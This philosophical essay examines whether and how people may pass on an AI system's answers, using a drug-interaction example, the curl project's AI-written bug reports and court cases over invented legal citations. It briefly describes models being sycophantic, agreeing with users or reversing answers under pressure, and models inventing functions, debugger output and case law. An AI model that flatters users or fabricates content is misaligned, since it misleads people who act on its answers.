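Suppose the model answers questions like this one correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. The probability that it outputs "safe" is then 0.9 if the drugs are safe together and 0.1 if they are not. Dividing 0.9 by 0.1 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 9, which means the evidence is nine times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. A committee that considered the two possibilities equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and should now have odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If it had reason to think that nine in ten combinations of this type were harmful, it would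 have started with odds of 1 to 9 and should now have even odds, or a probability of only 50%.

The words "whichever answer is true" are important. If nine in ten drug pairs on a test were safe, a model that labeled every pair "safe" would score 90%, but its answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anybody's mind. The committee therefore needs to know how often the model labels harmful pairs "safe", which a single accuracy figure does not show.

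Even in the favourable case, a 10% chance of harm is far too high for a hospital to approve the combination. The instrument view is only that the committee has some evidence before anybody vouches for the claim, and on these numbers the committee has quite a lot.

### What relaying does to the evidence

The administrator pasted the model's words into an email, which preserved all of this evidence. Word of mouth is less reliable. Suppose each person who retells the claim reverses it 5% of the time, turning "safe" into "unsafe" or vice versa. A version is correct after a retelling if it was correct before and the reteller kept it, or if it was wrong before and the reteller reversed it. If the accuracy before the retelling was a, the accuracy afterwards is 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a. Each retelling shrinks the distance between the accuracy and 50% by a tenth. Starting from 90%, the accuracy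 after n retellings is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^n.

| Retellings | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 86% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 79% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 64% | 1.8 |

When people repeat a claim, they probably leave out details more often than they completely reverse its meaning. They might drop "at standard doses", or forget the note that a machine produced the claim.

Relaying an output may weaken it as evidence only slightly, but relaying alone can never strengthen it. What a relayer with no knowledge of pharmacology says about the drugs depends only on the model's output and on errors unrelated to whether the drugs are safe. The likelihood ratio of the relayed message must therefore lie between those of the outputs that might have led to it. In this example, the ratio is 9 for an output of "safe" and one ninth for "unsafe", so no relayed message can have a ratio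 above 9. The same limit applies when several people repeat one output.

A relayer who can judge a chatbot's answers can improve considerably on its reliability by forwarding only those they judge to be true. Iizuka models a reader who either believes or ignores what a chatbot says. If the chatbot is right with probability a, and the reader correctly tells true answers from false ones with probability b, then the proportion of the reader's resulting beliefs that are true is ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time, 93% of those beliefs are true. A reader who can only guess has a b of 50%, which leaves the figure at 60%. Iizuka is cautious about how good people's filters are. The filters may respond to signs of error that humans give and machines do not, and people who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may apply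 the wrong filters.

An incompetent filter can be worse than none. Suppose the administrator would like the combination approved, asks the question up to three times, and forwards the first "safe" that appears. If the model's errors are independent from one run to the next, a safe pair will produce at least one "safe" 99.9% of the time, but a harmful pair will also produce one 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.7, although every word of the email is accurate. (If the model repeats the same error on every run, asking again makes no difference.)

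The idea that testimony weakens as it is passed on is old. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses to it. He thought the rule reasonable because a report loses force the further it gets from the original. In 1699 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* published an anonymous calculation of the credibility of human testimony, which historians usually attribute to the clergyman George Hooper. In this calculation, each witness in a chain has a credibility below one, and the chain's credibility is the product of these numbers. A chain of five witnesses who are each 95% credible has a credibility of 77%, and a long enough chain has almost none.

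In the drug example, by contrast, the accuracy levels off at 50%, since a second reversal can undo the first. The two calculations are compatible, because a chain with a joint credibility close to zero and a chain with 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question both give almost no reason to believe the claim. The claim may still be true for other reasons.

### When nobody knows the model's record

The 90% figure was only an assumption. Someone who relays a model's answer rarely knows how often the model is right about drug interactions, and the committee may not know either. Its members may have found chatbots dependable for drafting letters, but that is a weak basis for meeting Sosa's second condition in pharmacology.

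Some reliabilists would reply that the committee does not need to know. Sosa points out that ordinary people rely on satellite navigation with little idea of how it works, and on this approach, whether they gain knowledge depends mostly on whether the device is actually reliable. This might explain how a committee member could gain knowledge, but it gives little help to a committee that has to decide today, because the members cannot tell whether their instrument is reliable.

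A better reply is that uncertainty about a model's reliability weakens the evidence without eliminating it. Suppose the committee thinks it equally likely that the model is right 90% of the time and that it does no better than a coin toss. Its expected accuracy is then 70%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3, and raises a prior of 50% to 70%. If the relayer names the model and version instead of just calling the answer "AI-generated", the committee may be able to find published test results and estimate the accuracy better.

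Looking up the model's success rate raises a further difficulty, which critics of reliabilism call the *generality problem*. The administrator's question belongs to many classes: medical questions, questions about drug interactions, and questions about these two types of drug. The model may have a different success rate on each. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but it probably has the fewest test results.

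### Reliability on similar questions

Freiman and Miller, drawing on the historian Hasok Chang, describe early water and mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used what they knew about the likely causes to reduce the discrepancy, then used the best instruments as the standard for the next generation. After a long series of such steps, a nurse can assume that a thermometer accurate at 38 and 40 degrees is also accurate at 39. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models that would let a committee infer success on one pair of drugs from success on another.

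Recent models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and across the variants. The gap between solving a family's questions at least once and solving them every time was about 8 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80 for the least consistent.

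These results damage the instrument view less than they may seem to. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, so much of the drop is expected from the single-try scores. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the administrator's question does not. A committee that receives one answer to one question should care mainly about single-try accuracy on questions of that type.

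The results do show that a model can succeed on one version of a question and fail on another that a person would consider equivalent. Anyone can see that a count of coffee mugs is wrong, but an administrator who got a wrong answer to one wording of the drug question would not notice, and would not know that a different wording might have produced the right one. Asking in several ways offers some protection, since conflicting answers are a warning. Matching answers are less informative, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

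### Answers that depend on the question

Unlike a thermometer reading, a language model's answer depends on how the user words the question, and models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe or want, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the administrator asked, "Can you confirm that these two are fine together?" and this wording led the model to answer "safe" for about 95% of safe pairs and 50% of harmful ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.9, so a 50% prior that the pair is safe would rise only to about 66%. The model would identify more of the safe pairs than before, but a "safe" answer would be much weaker evidence that a pair is safe.

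Conversation makes the problem worse. *The Inconsistency Critique* distinguishes a mere source, such as a thermometer, which people check only for calibration, from an informant, whom they also challenge and whose corrections they accept. People treat chatbots as informants. They object to an answer, and the chatbot replies that they were right. If the administrator argued with a first answer of "not recommended" until the model changed it to "safe", the final answer partly reflects the opinion of someone who knows no pharmacology.

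Defenders of the instrument view can reply that thermometer readings also depend on the user. A patient who has just drunk hot tea will seem to have a fever. Doctors trust the nurse's figure partly because they assume the nurse followed the usual procedure, which is in effect part of the instrument. By the same reasoning, the instrument in the administrator's case is the model, the prompt and the rest of the conversation, and a faithful report has to include them all. A committee that received the full exchange could spot a leading question and have someone ask the same model a neutral one.

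This reply seems right, but it means that people who relay AI output must do more than the view first suggested. The nurse can report a temperature in a few words because everyone knows how nurses take temperatures. There is no standard way to ask a chatbot about drugs, and the answer may also depend on uploaded documents, on instructions from the company that runs the service or on what the system has stored about the user. The administrator may not know about some of these. The email quotes the output accurately and says it came from an AI system, but leaves out the question.

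## The view that a clear label is enough

Supporters of the labelling view would ask little more of the administrator. She can truthfully say "An AI system says these drugs are safe together, and I can't check it" without knowing any pharmacology. The committee may include someone who can judge the answer, as Tom's doctors could judge the suggestion his partner brought them. If people passed on only what they could assess themselves, such suggestions would stay with those least able to use them.

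In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk imagines that speakers could not hedge, that is, add words such as "I think" or "probably". A plain statement normally signals that the speaker knows it to be true, so speakers who didn't know would have to either mislead their hearers or keep quiet and withhold weak but useful information. Hedging lets them share that information without claiming to know it, and the administrator's note seems to do the same.

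### What a hedge does

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) uses "hedge" for an expression that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. Some hedges express a weak attitude, as in "Jane left the party, I think", and others point to a weak source, as in "Jane reportedly left the party". Both kinds remove the suggestion that the speaker knows the claim is true. "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" sounds natural, whereas "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds contradictory, because the unhedged statement implies that the speaker knows.

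Benton and van Elswyk think that speakers' responsibility depends on how much they claim to know. Speakers ought to know what they flatly state, but someone who offers a guess only has to be guessing. They leave open whether a hedged assertion is a weak assertion or a different act, such as a conjecture. Either way, speakers who accurately describe how much they know have done nothing wrong, and the labelling view depends on this.

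Van Elswyk also holds that testimony by itself warrants at most the position the speaker signals. If a speaker says the drugs are possibly safe, the committee may treat safety only as a possibility. Hearsay signals even less. A person can coherently say "They're safe together, I heard, but I don't believe it", so "I heard" does not commit the speaker to any opinion, and "an AI system says" seems to work the same way. If the committee had only the administrator's word, it would have almost no reason to think the drugs safe. But the limit applies only to testimony, so a committee that knows the model's record can take that into account too.

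A hedge can also credit a position to another person. Van Elswyk writes in *Hedging in discourse* that it signals that "the speaker or someone else" is in the stated position. "According to an AI system" has the same grammar as "according to the ward pharmacist", but it names nobody the committee can question.

### Four kinds of disclaimer

People who pass on AI output may add that an AI wrote it, that they can't judge it, that it may be wrong, or that they aren't endorsing it. People tend to treat these four disclaimers as interchangeable. The administrator used only the first two.

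If an answer is labelled "an AI wrote this", the committee knows where the words came from but not whether anyone checked them afterwards. A pharmacist who had checked every word could attach the same label as someone who had not read the answer.

The administrator's "I can't judge it" lets the committee know that the administrator would have forwarded a wrong answer just as readily. But the disclaimer works only if senders recognize when they can't judge an answer. Someone who has read a few articles about drug interactions may sincerely believe they can, and leave the disclaimer out.

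"It may be wrong" is the least informative of the four, because almost any statement about drugs may be wrong, including a pharmacist's. It might remind a hurried reader that errors happen. It would be more useful if it gave a rate or a reason, for instance that the model labels one harmful pair in ten "safe", or that it often overlooks kidney disease, but the administrator can't supply either. The wording may even mislead, since a reader could think the sender has noticed something doubtful.

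Saying "I am not claiming this" limits whom the committee can complain to but doesn't change the claim. Van Elswyk argues that prefaces such as "Don't hold me to this, but" are not hedges, because they reduce the speaker's responsibility without withdrawing the signal that the speaker knows. A pharmacist worried about a lawsuit might refuse to endorse something they were sure of. Hearers gain nothing from such a preface, and they may reasonably wonder what the speaker is trying to avoid.

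These differences matter when an organisation decides what its staff must write. A rule that requires only the words "AI-generated" lets the administrator omit what the committee most needs to know, which is that nobody competent has checked the answer. "No pharmacist has checked this" would be more useful to the committee, even without mentioning AI.

### What forwarding implies

The same words can be a report in one conversation and an answer in another. In an example from Benton and van Elswyk, someone says "Jane probably left the party". This is a plain claim about probability if the question was who probably left, but a hedged claim that Jane left if the question was who left. The committee is deciding whether patients can take the two drugs together, so it will naturally read the administrator's report as a weak answer to that question.

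Someone who forwards an AI's answer can decline to vouch for its truth, but can't easily deny suggesting that it is worth reading, because they are asking people to read it. If the administrator's note had added, "and I see no reason for you to read it", the committee would have wondered why the administrator sent the email.

Rumours spread partly in this way. A rumour is a claim that passes from person to person with no one known to be responsible for it, and people often repeat one with an honest preface such as "I don't know if it's true, but". If they chose to repeat it because it was surprising or welcome, their choice is no sign that it is accurate. The administrator's email is better than a rumour in that the committee knows the source.

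So the person passing on the answer does make a practical claim, that checking it is likely to be worth the effort. Roughly, this is true if the chance that the answer is right, multiplied by the benefit of a right answer, is greater than the effort of checking. The administrator may know the benefit, because the combination is on the agenda. But they don't know how likely the model is to be right, and somebody else will have to do the checking.

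### Labels required by law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act puts a version of the labelling view into law. Its transparency obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that companies may have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system or when content is AI-generated. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the article also covers deepfakes and text on matters of public interest, though deepfakes made before 2 August need no label.

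Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

A reader who sees one of these labels learns that a machine was involved, but not whether anyone competent checked the result. The rule for public-interest text has an exemption that comes closer to the answerability view. According to Usercentrics, a company that sells consent software, it applies when a human has reviewed AI-assisted content before publication. The Act also requires that a person or organisation hold editorial responsibility for the text, so in effect a publisher can replace the label by answering for what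 it publishes. The rule would not cover the administrator's email, because it went to a committee and not to the public.

Automatic marking could not replace the administrator's note, because readers can learn whether a sender endorses a text and is competent to judge it only if somebody tells them. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, discusses Content Credentials, an industry system that attaches a signed history to a file. The history can show how someone made and changed the file, but not whether its claims are true. No existing tool can reliably show that a person has "adopted" a text, meaning knowingly put it forward as their own.

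### The reports sent to curl

Many people have sent the software project curl AI output they could not judge. Curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. From 2019 the project paid people $500 to $10,000 for reporting security flaws.

Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk by Stenberg on what chatbots did to this arrangement. People asked a model to find a flaw and sent in whatever it returned, and many sincerely believed it had found one. In May 2025 a reporter described an attack using HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The report looked credible, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. When the maintainers asked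 such reporters questions, they often received a chatbot's apologies. The reporters could not answer the questions themselves and only slowed the exchange down.

Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports to curl had proved genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", or junk written by a model, so most of the false alarms were not obviously the work of AI. Three or four members of a seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Since one report in twenty was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

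Stenberg introduced a submission form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account, and public shaming helped only a little. The project finally stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also moved its reporting to a different platform. Stenberg called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026) and reversed it on 1 March, but did not restore the payments.

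Defenders of the labelling view can fairly reply that these reporters broke its rule by presenting the flaws as real, and usually as critical. The administrator did nothing like that. But what happened to the form suggests a practical problem. Readers may give labelled output less attention, so a sender who hopes to earn $10,000 has a strong reason to leave the label off. The administrator has no such motive and has colleagues who will remember a deception. Labels are probably most reliable in settings like the administrator's, where people already have reasons to be honest with each other.

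Honest labels would not have saved curl's maintainers much work either. A flaw in curl could affect an enormous number of devices, so they have to examine any report that might be right. Checking a report still takes hours, even if the sender has spent a few seconds adding "I can't check this."

### When the reports improved

The reports then got much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, before the wave of AI reports. Almost every report now involved AI. If each report still took as long to examine, the team was spending roughly 10 to 80 hours per genuine vulnerability, about a third of the earlier figure.

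The total burden still grew because many more reports arrived. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in *The pressure* as saying that the team received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that others can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other recent posts. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg. The paid programme produced the same number from 2019 to July 2025.

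A source label is of little use to curl now, because if nearly every report comes from AI, the true and false ones would carry the same label. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name their tool and that the project doesn't care. He instead advises them to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining the problem in a few sentences, and to go away and study it if they can't. He also asks them to report only what they believe is real and to include a *reproducer*, a small program that the team can run to see the flaw occur. Without one, he points out, the team has to write it.

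A reproducer partly makes up for what someone relaying a bug report doesn't know. Even with a poor grasp of curl's code, they can run the reproducer and see whether curl crashes, and AI tools can now write one with a prompt or two. The administrator has nothing equivalent to attach to "safe at standard doses".

### Receivers who want unverified leads

Some people want output that nobody has checked. The curl project signed up in October 2026 for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important free software for flaws. On 5 November the project received an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Its recommended fix would have replaced correct code with a version that had the flaw it warned about.

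Only 11% of the 45 entries were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but 41 identified real problems, so this was a poor list of vulnerabilities but a very good list of things to fix. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but greatly overused the label "vulnerability". An employee of Anthropic had already used the scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A rule against passing on AI findings would have been bad for curl's users, although the report of that flaw came from a specialist who supplied a full demonstration.

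Even willing receivers have limits. When Stenberg wrote his post, he still had eleven of the bugs to deal with and was considering leaving the programme if its findings remained so trivial. But the project had asked for the reports and had people who could judge them, and many came with reproducers and suggested fixes. The hospital committee had not asked for an AI answer and may have no one who can assess it.

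It also matters whether the output is a warning or an all-clear. Curl's reports were warnings, and a reader who takes a warning seriously investigates it. If the model had answered "dangerous together", the administrator would have had a good reason to forward it, because checking would take a pharmacist half an hour and might prevent a serious injury. "Safe at standard doses" encourages the committee to skip the check. If the committee has the pharmacist check anyway, the answer has saved little time, unless it came with reasons or references that speed up the work. If the committee skips the check, it approves the combination based on an answer that no competent person has examined.

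An unverified "safe" could still help a pharmacist decide which of fifty combinations to review first. The pharmacist would start with the ones the model called dangerous. For a single combination, the administrator could have sent the pharmacist the question instead.

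## Whether people may assert what they cannot explain

The administrator told the committee only what a model had answered. Suppose the email had left out the note and said, "These two drugs are safe together", and that this was true and the model reliable. Supporters of the answerability view would still object, because the administrator could not defend the claim to a doctor who challenged it. Supporters of the instrument view may not see a problem, since people constantly state things they learned from others and could not explain, such as that aspirin thins the blood.

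### The knowledge norm

Philosophers discuss this question in terms of norms of assertion, the rules for when a statement is proper and when others may criticise it. The best-known is the *knowledge norm*, which says that one should assert something only if one knows it. Timothy Williamson defended it in 1996, and Carter and Gordon (2011) describe two kinds of evidence for it in *Norms of Assertion*. The norm explains why people sound contradictory when they state something and add that they don't know it. It also explains why someone without inside information should not tell a lottery ticket holder "Your ticket didn't win" before the result is announced, even though this is almost certainly true.

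Some philosophers think the norm is too strict. Suppose Lewis sees James's car outside the opera house, knows that James loves opera and says that James is at the opera. If James had in fact parked there and gone for a walk, it seems harsh to blame Lewis for being wrong. Lackey and others have defended different versions of a weaker norm, on which speakers need only good reasons for what they assert.

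The dispute about relaying concerns the other half of the knowledge norm, the *sufficiency* claim that knowing something is enough to entitle a person to assert it. Being entitled means only that nobody can fault the speaker's grounds. The statement might still be rude or break a promise. One can accept that assertion requires knowledge without accepting that knowledge is enough, because some situations might require more.

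### The oncologist and the student

Lackey's main argument against the sufficiency claim is a case called DOCTOR. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, orders scans for Derek, who has abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, and she is right.

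Lackey thinks that Matilda knows Derek has cancer, since it is true, she believes it and she heard it from a reliable person. Lackey calls this *isolated second-hand knowledge*, second-hand because it rests entirely on Nancy's word and isolated because Matilda knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. If Derek asked what the scans showed or how large the tumour was, Matilda could not tell him. Lackey concludes that she should not have flatly asserted the diagnosis, because patients have a right to expect that their oncologist can explain a diagnosis at least in part.

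This restriction applies only where hearers can reasonably expect more than a relayed fact. Lackey sees nothing wrong with Matilda mentioning the diagnosis to her husband over dinner. But a professor who praises a student's writing in a reference after only hearing about it from a colleague makes the same mistake Matilda made with her patient.

Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, finds this hard to reconcile with another of Lackey's verdicts. Grief over his daughter's autism has made Sebastian, a paediatrician, doubt that vaccines are safe. He still tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism, because he recognises that all the evidence shows this. Lackey approves of Sebastian even though he doesn't believe what he says, but disapproves of Matilda even though she knows that what she says is true. The two verdicts are consistent if an expert's grasp of the evidence, which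 the administrator lacks, matters more than the expert's belief.

### What Derek can expect

Benton varies the case so that Nancy, now a qualified oncologist, sits in on the appointment. Matilda's grounds are the same, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with her telling Derek the diagnosis, since Nancy can answer his questions. Benton concludes that the fault in the original case cannot lie in Matilda's grounds. At most, Derek can expect someone in the conversation to be able to explain the diagnosis.

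Benton considers a rule under which experts may assert something only if they know it and have good reason to think somebody can explain it to the hearer on the spot. He finds even that too strict, because Matilda could give Derek the diagnosis, admit that she has not had time to review the results properly, and offer another appointment to go through them. Lackey discusses a similar admission and thinks Derek could still resent being told. Benton replies that any such resentment would concern compassion or professional conduct, not the quality of Matilda's evidence.

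If Lackey is right, experts cannot make up for missing grounds by admitting that they lack them. This does not count against the administrator's note, because the administrator never said that the drugs were safe. Matilda, by contrast, says that Derek has cancer and then admits that she can't explain why.

Carter and Gordon think that Matilda lacks a necessary understanding of why Nancy diagnosed Derek with pancreatic cancer. She would need to be able to complete the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because" with something informative. She does not need to know why Derek developed the disease. She also does not need to understand cancer in general, since a technician who could interpret only scans of the pancreas could properly give Derek the result. Carter and Gordon apply this requirement only to some assertions; someone who says that a bird is yellow, for example,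 only needs to have seen it.

Another critic, Peter Milne, objects that Matilda has merely failed in her social role. Following Lackey, Carter and Gordon answer that professions have rules for these roles because hearers need speakers with better grounds. If specialists could base a diagnosis on one colleague's word, patients would have less reason to consult them. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Knowledge, Assertion and Intellectual Humility*, note that Lackey has since defended the original cases against Benton and does not think understanding is what Matilda lacks.

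### The argument from the division of labour

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, don't share Lackey's intuition about Matilda. In their first counterexample, Mary, a GP, orders blood tests for David because she suspects a lingering infection. The laboratory reports that he is anaemic, and she tells him so. The laboratory's report is her only reason to think he is anaemic, but she has done nothing wrong.

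One could reply that a GP lacks the expertise to analyse the blood herself, so Bird and Hills imagine Sarah, a haematologist who has it. Her laboratory sends her the underlying data in difficult cases but only the result in straightforward ones, where she would waste time reaching the same conclusion. If Lackey's rule covered every expert, Sarah could tell a patient with a difficult case that they are anaemic, but not a patient with a straightforward one.

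The rule also has an odd consequence for Matilda. She may say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer, because the hospital's statistics on Nancy's reliability support this and Matilda is not an expert on statistics. She may also say that whatever Nancy knows is true. But she may not say that Derek has cancer, which obviously follows from these two claims.

Bird and Hills rely most on how science works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, briefed the public on infections, variants and vaccines, although colleagues and other organisations had done most of the analysis. The leader of a physics project may likewise announce a result that depends on one team's experiment and another team's proof. Checking both would take the leader weeks and would probably be less reliable than the teams' own checks. Much of science would break a rule that experts may assert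 only what they have assessed themselves.

This is a strong argument against a general ban on experts relaying what they cannot explain, but a weaker defence of the administrator. The project leader chose the teams and knew how they worked, and Whitty could direct questions to the people who had analysed the data. Bird and Hills count judicious trust in others as part of expertise, but someone who forwards a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject may have used very little judgement in trusting it.

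They also suggest why some of Lackey's cases seem troubling. In one, a congressional committee asks a NASA manager why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. He has neglected his duties and repeats the one sentence a co-worker told him, that a seal failed. The committee chose him for his credentials, which are evidence that he is a skilled engineer but not that he chooses informants well. His answer may be true, but the committee cannot know that it is. The hospital committee is in a similar position, since an administrator's job is no evidence of skill in judging language models.

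### When an AI system replaces the student

If Matilda had got the diagnosis from an AI system, she might not know it. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, denies that she knows it even in the original case, because Nancy deserves the credit for getting it right and Matilda could not answer Derek's follow-up questions. This seems too strict, because by the same reasoning a traveller who follows a stranger's correct directions would not know the way.

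*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* makes a narrower argument about machines. It considers a doctor who uses an opaque AI system, one whose workings nobody can follow, to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The stakes are high, the system could malfunction, and the doctor could not check its output. The paper argues that the doctor's belief could easily have been false, even if the prediction is correct and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. The doctor therefore doesn't know that the prediction is correct, because being right by luck is incompatible with knowledge.

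This argument might also apply to Sarah, who could not detect a malfunction in a result that arrives without data. But her laboratory has a procedure for recognising difficult cases and sending them to her. A chatbot may sound equally confident on easy and difficult questions, and the administrator cannot tell which are which. The administrator also lacks the doctor's evidence of reliability, so on the knowledge norm a flat "These two drugs are safe together" would be improper even if true. A published success rate would help, but perhaps not enough. If the model is right 99% of the time, the claim is very probable, but the lottery example suggests that high probability does not always entitle people to make a flat statement. The administrator could still properly report the success rate.

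The model also differs from Nancy in that it is always available for questions. Someone on the committee could ask whether the answer holds for patients with kidney disease and get a fluent reply in seconds. This is still different from having Nancy in the room in Benton's case, because Nancy has seen the scans and is a qualified oncologist. The committee would have as much trouble judging the model's second answer as its first. Curl's maintainers ran into this problem when they questioned people about their bug reports and received more chatbot text. A pharmacist, however, could find the model's explanation useful because it would contain specific claims to check.

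Lackey's additional duty falls on experts, so a pharmacist who forwarded the model's answer without reviewing it would have done something worse than the administrator, although the evidence would be identical. The difference is understandable, because the committee would naturally assume that a pharmacist had reviewed the answer. Non-experts are still bound by the knowledge norm, and they can take on an expert's duties by accepting an expert's task. If the committee had asked the administrator to advise it on the drugs, forwarding the model's answer would have been a poor response.

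Experts may be in Matilda's position more often. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional obligation to align their verdicts with the systems', even when they cannot explain those verdicts. A patient's interest in an accurate diagnosis would then conflict with their interest in an explanation. Under Lackey's rule, doctors could not flatly assert such a diagnosis, but they could still tell the patient what the system had concluded and how often it was right.

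### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have had to decide what professionals may do with unchecked AI text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi set out lawyers' duty more fully in February 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a lawyer had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief said that one real decision had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld it. The court found that the lawyer had used AI to write most or all of the brief, had verified none of it and had then been evasive. It ordered her to pay $2,500 and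 held that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

The same court had earlier considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Filers could not have submitted unchecked text, even if they labeled it as unchecked. The court dropped the proposal because its existing rules were sufficient.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) gave the English High Court's judgment on two cases involving fictitious citations. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, whom Sharp compares to lawyers who rely on a trainee's work. A lawyer in Matilda's position would therefore have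 to look at the scans.

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, whoever or whatever drafted it, so "the AI wrote it" is no defence. In *Ayinde*, an earlier judge could not determine whether AI had produced the five fictitious citations. He still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). A lawyer who blames the AI is usually admitting that they did not check its output. Courts also need to be able to trust what lawyers tell them, and someone must be accountable for a filing, which a model cannot be.

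A lawyer who merely passes on a colleague's brief can be at fault. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its invented authorities. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the colleagues.

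Labelling a brief "AI-generated, not checked" would help a lawyer only a little. In English law, putting false material before a court can be contempt if the person intends the court to treat it as genuine and either knows it is false or does not honestly believe it is true. Carelessness is not enough. A lawyer who used the label would hardly be trying to pass the brief off as genuine research, but would still have neglected the duty to check it.

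Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It cannot include errors that no court noticed. The database held 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline, and thinks that "all things considered" there are not many cases.

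Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who pass on AI output much as the administrator does. Courts apply the duty of accuracy to them too, but seem to punish them less. For the two weeks to 6 May 2026, Charlotin lists no financial penalty for anyone representing themselves, and many received only a warning. Lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200.

### Checking and understanding

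The courts' rules require checking, but not that every legal argument be correct, since lawyers routinely lose arguments without being punished. The understanding needed for the check depends on the error. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but only someone who can read a judgment can tell whether it supports an argument. Elrod observes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases or false accounts of them.

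*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the cases had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

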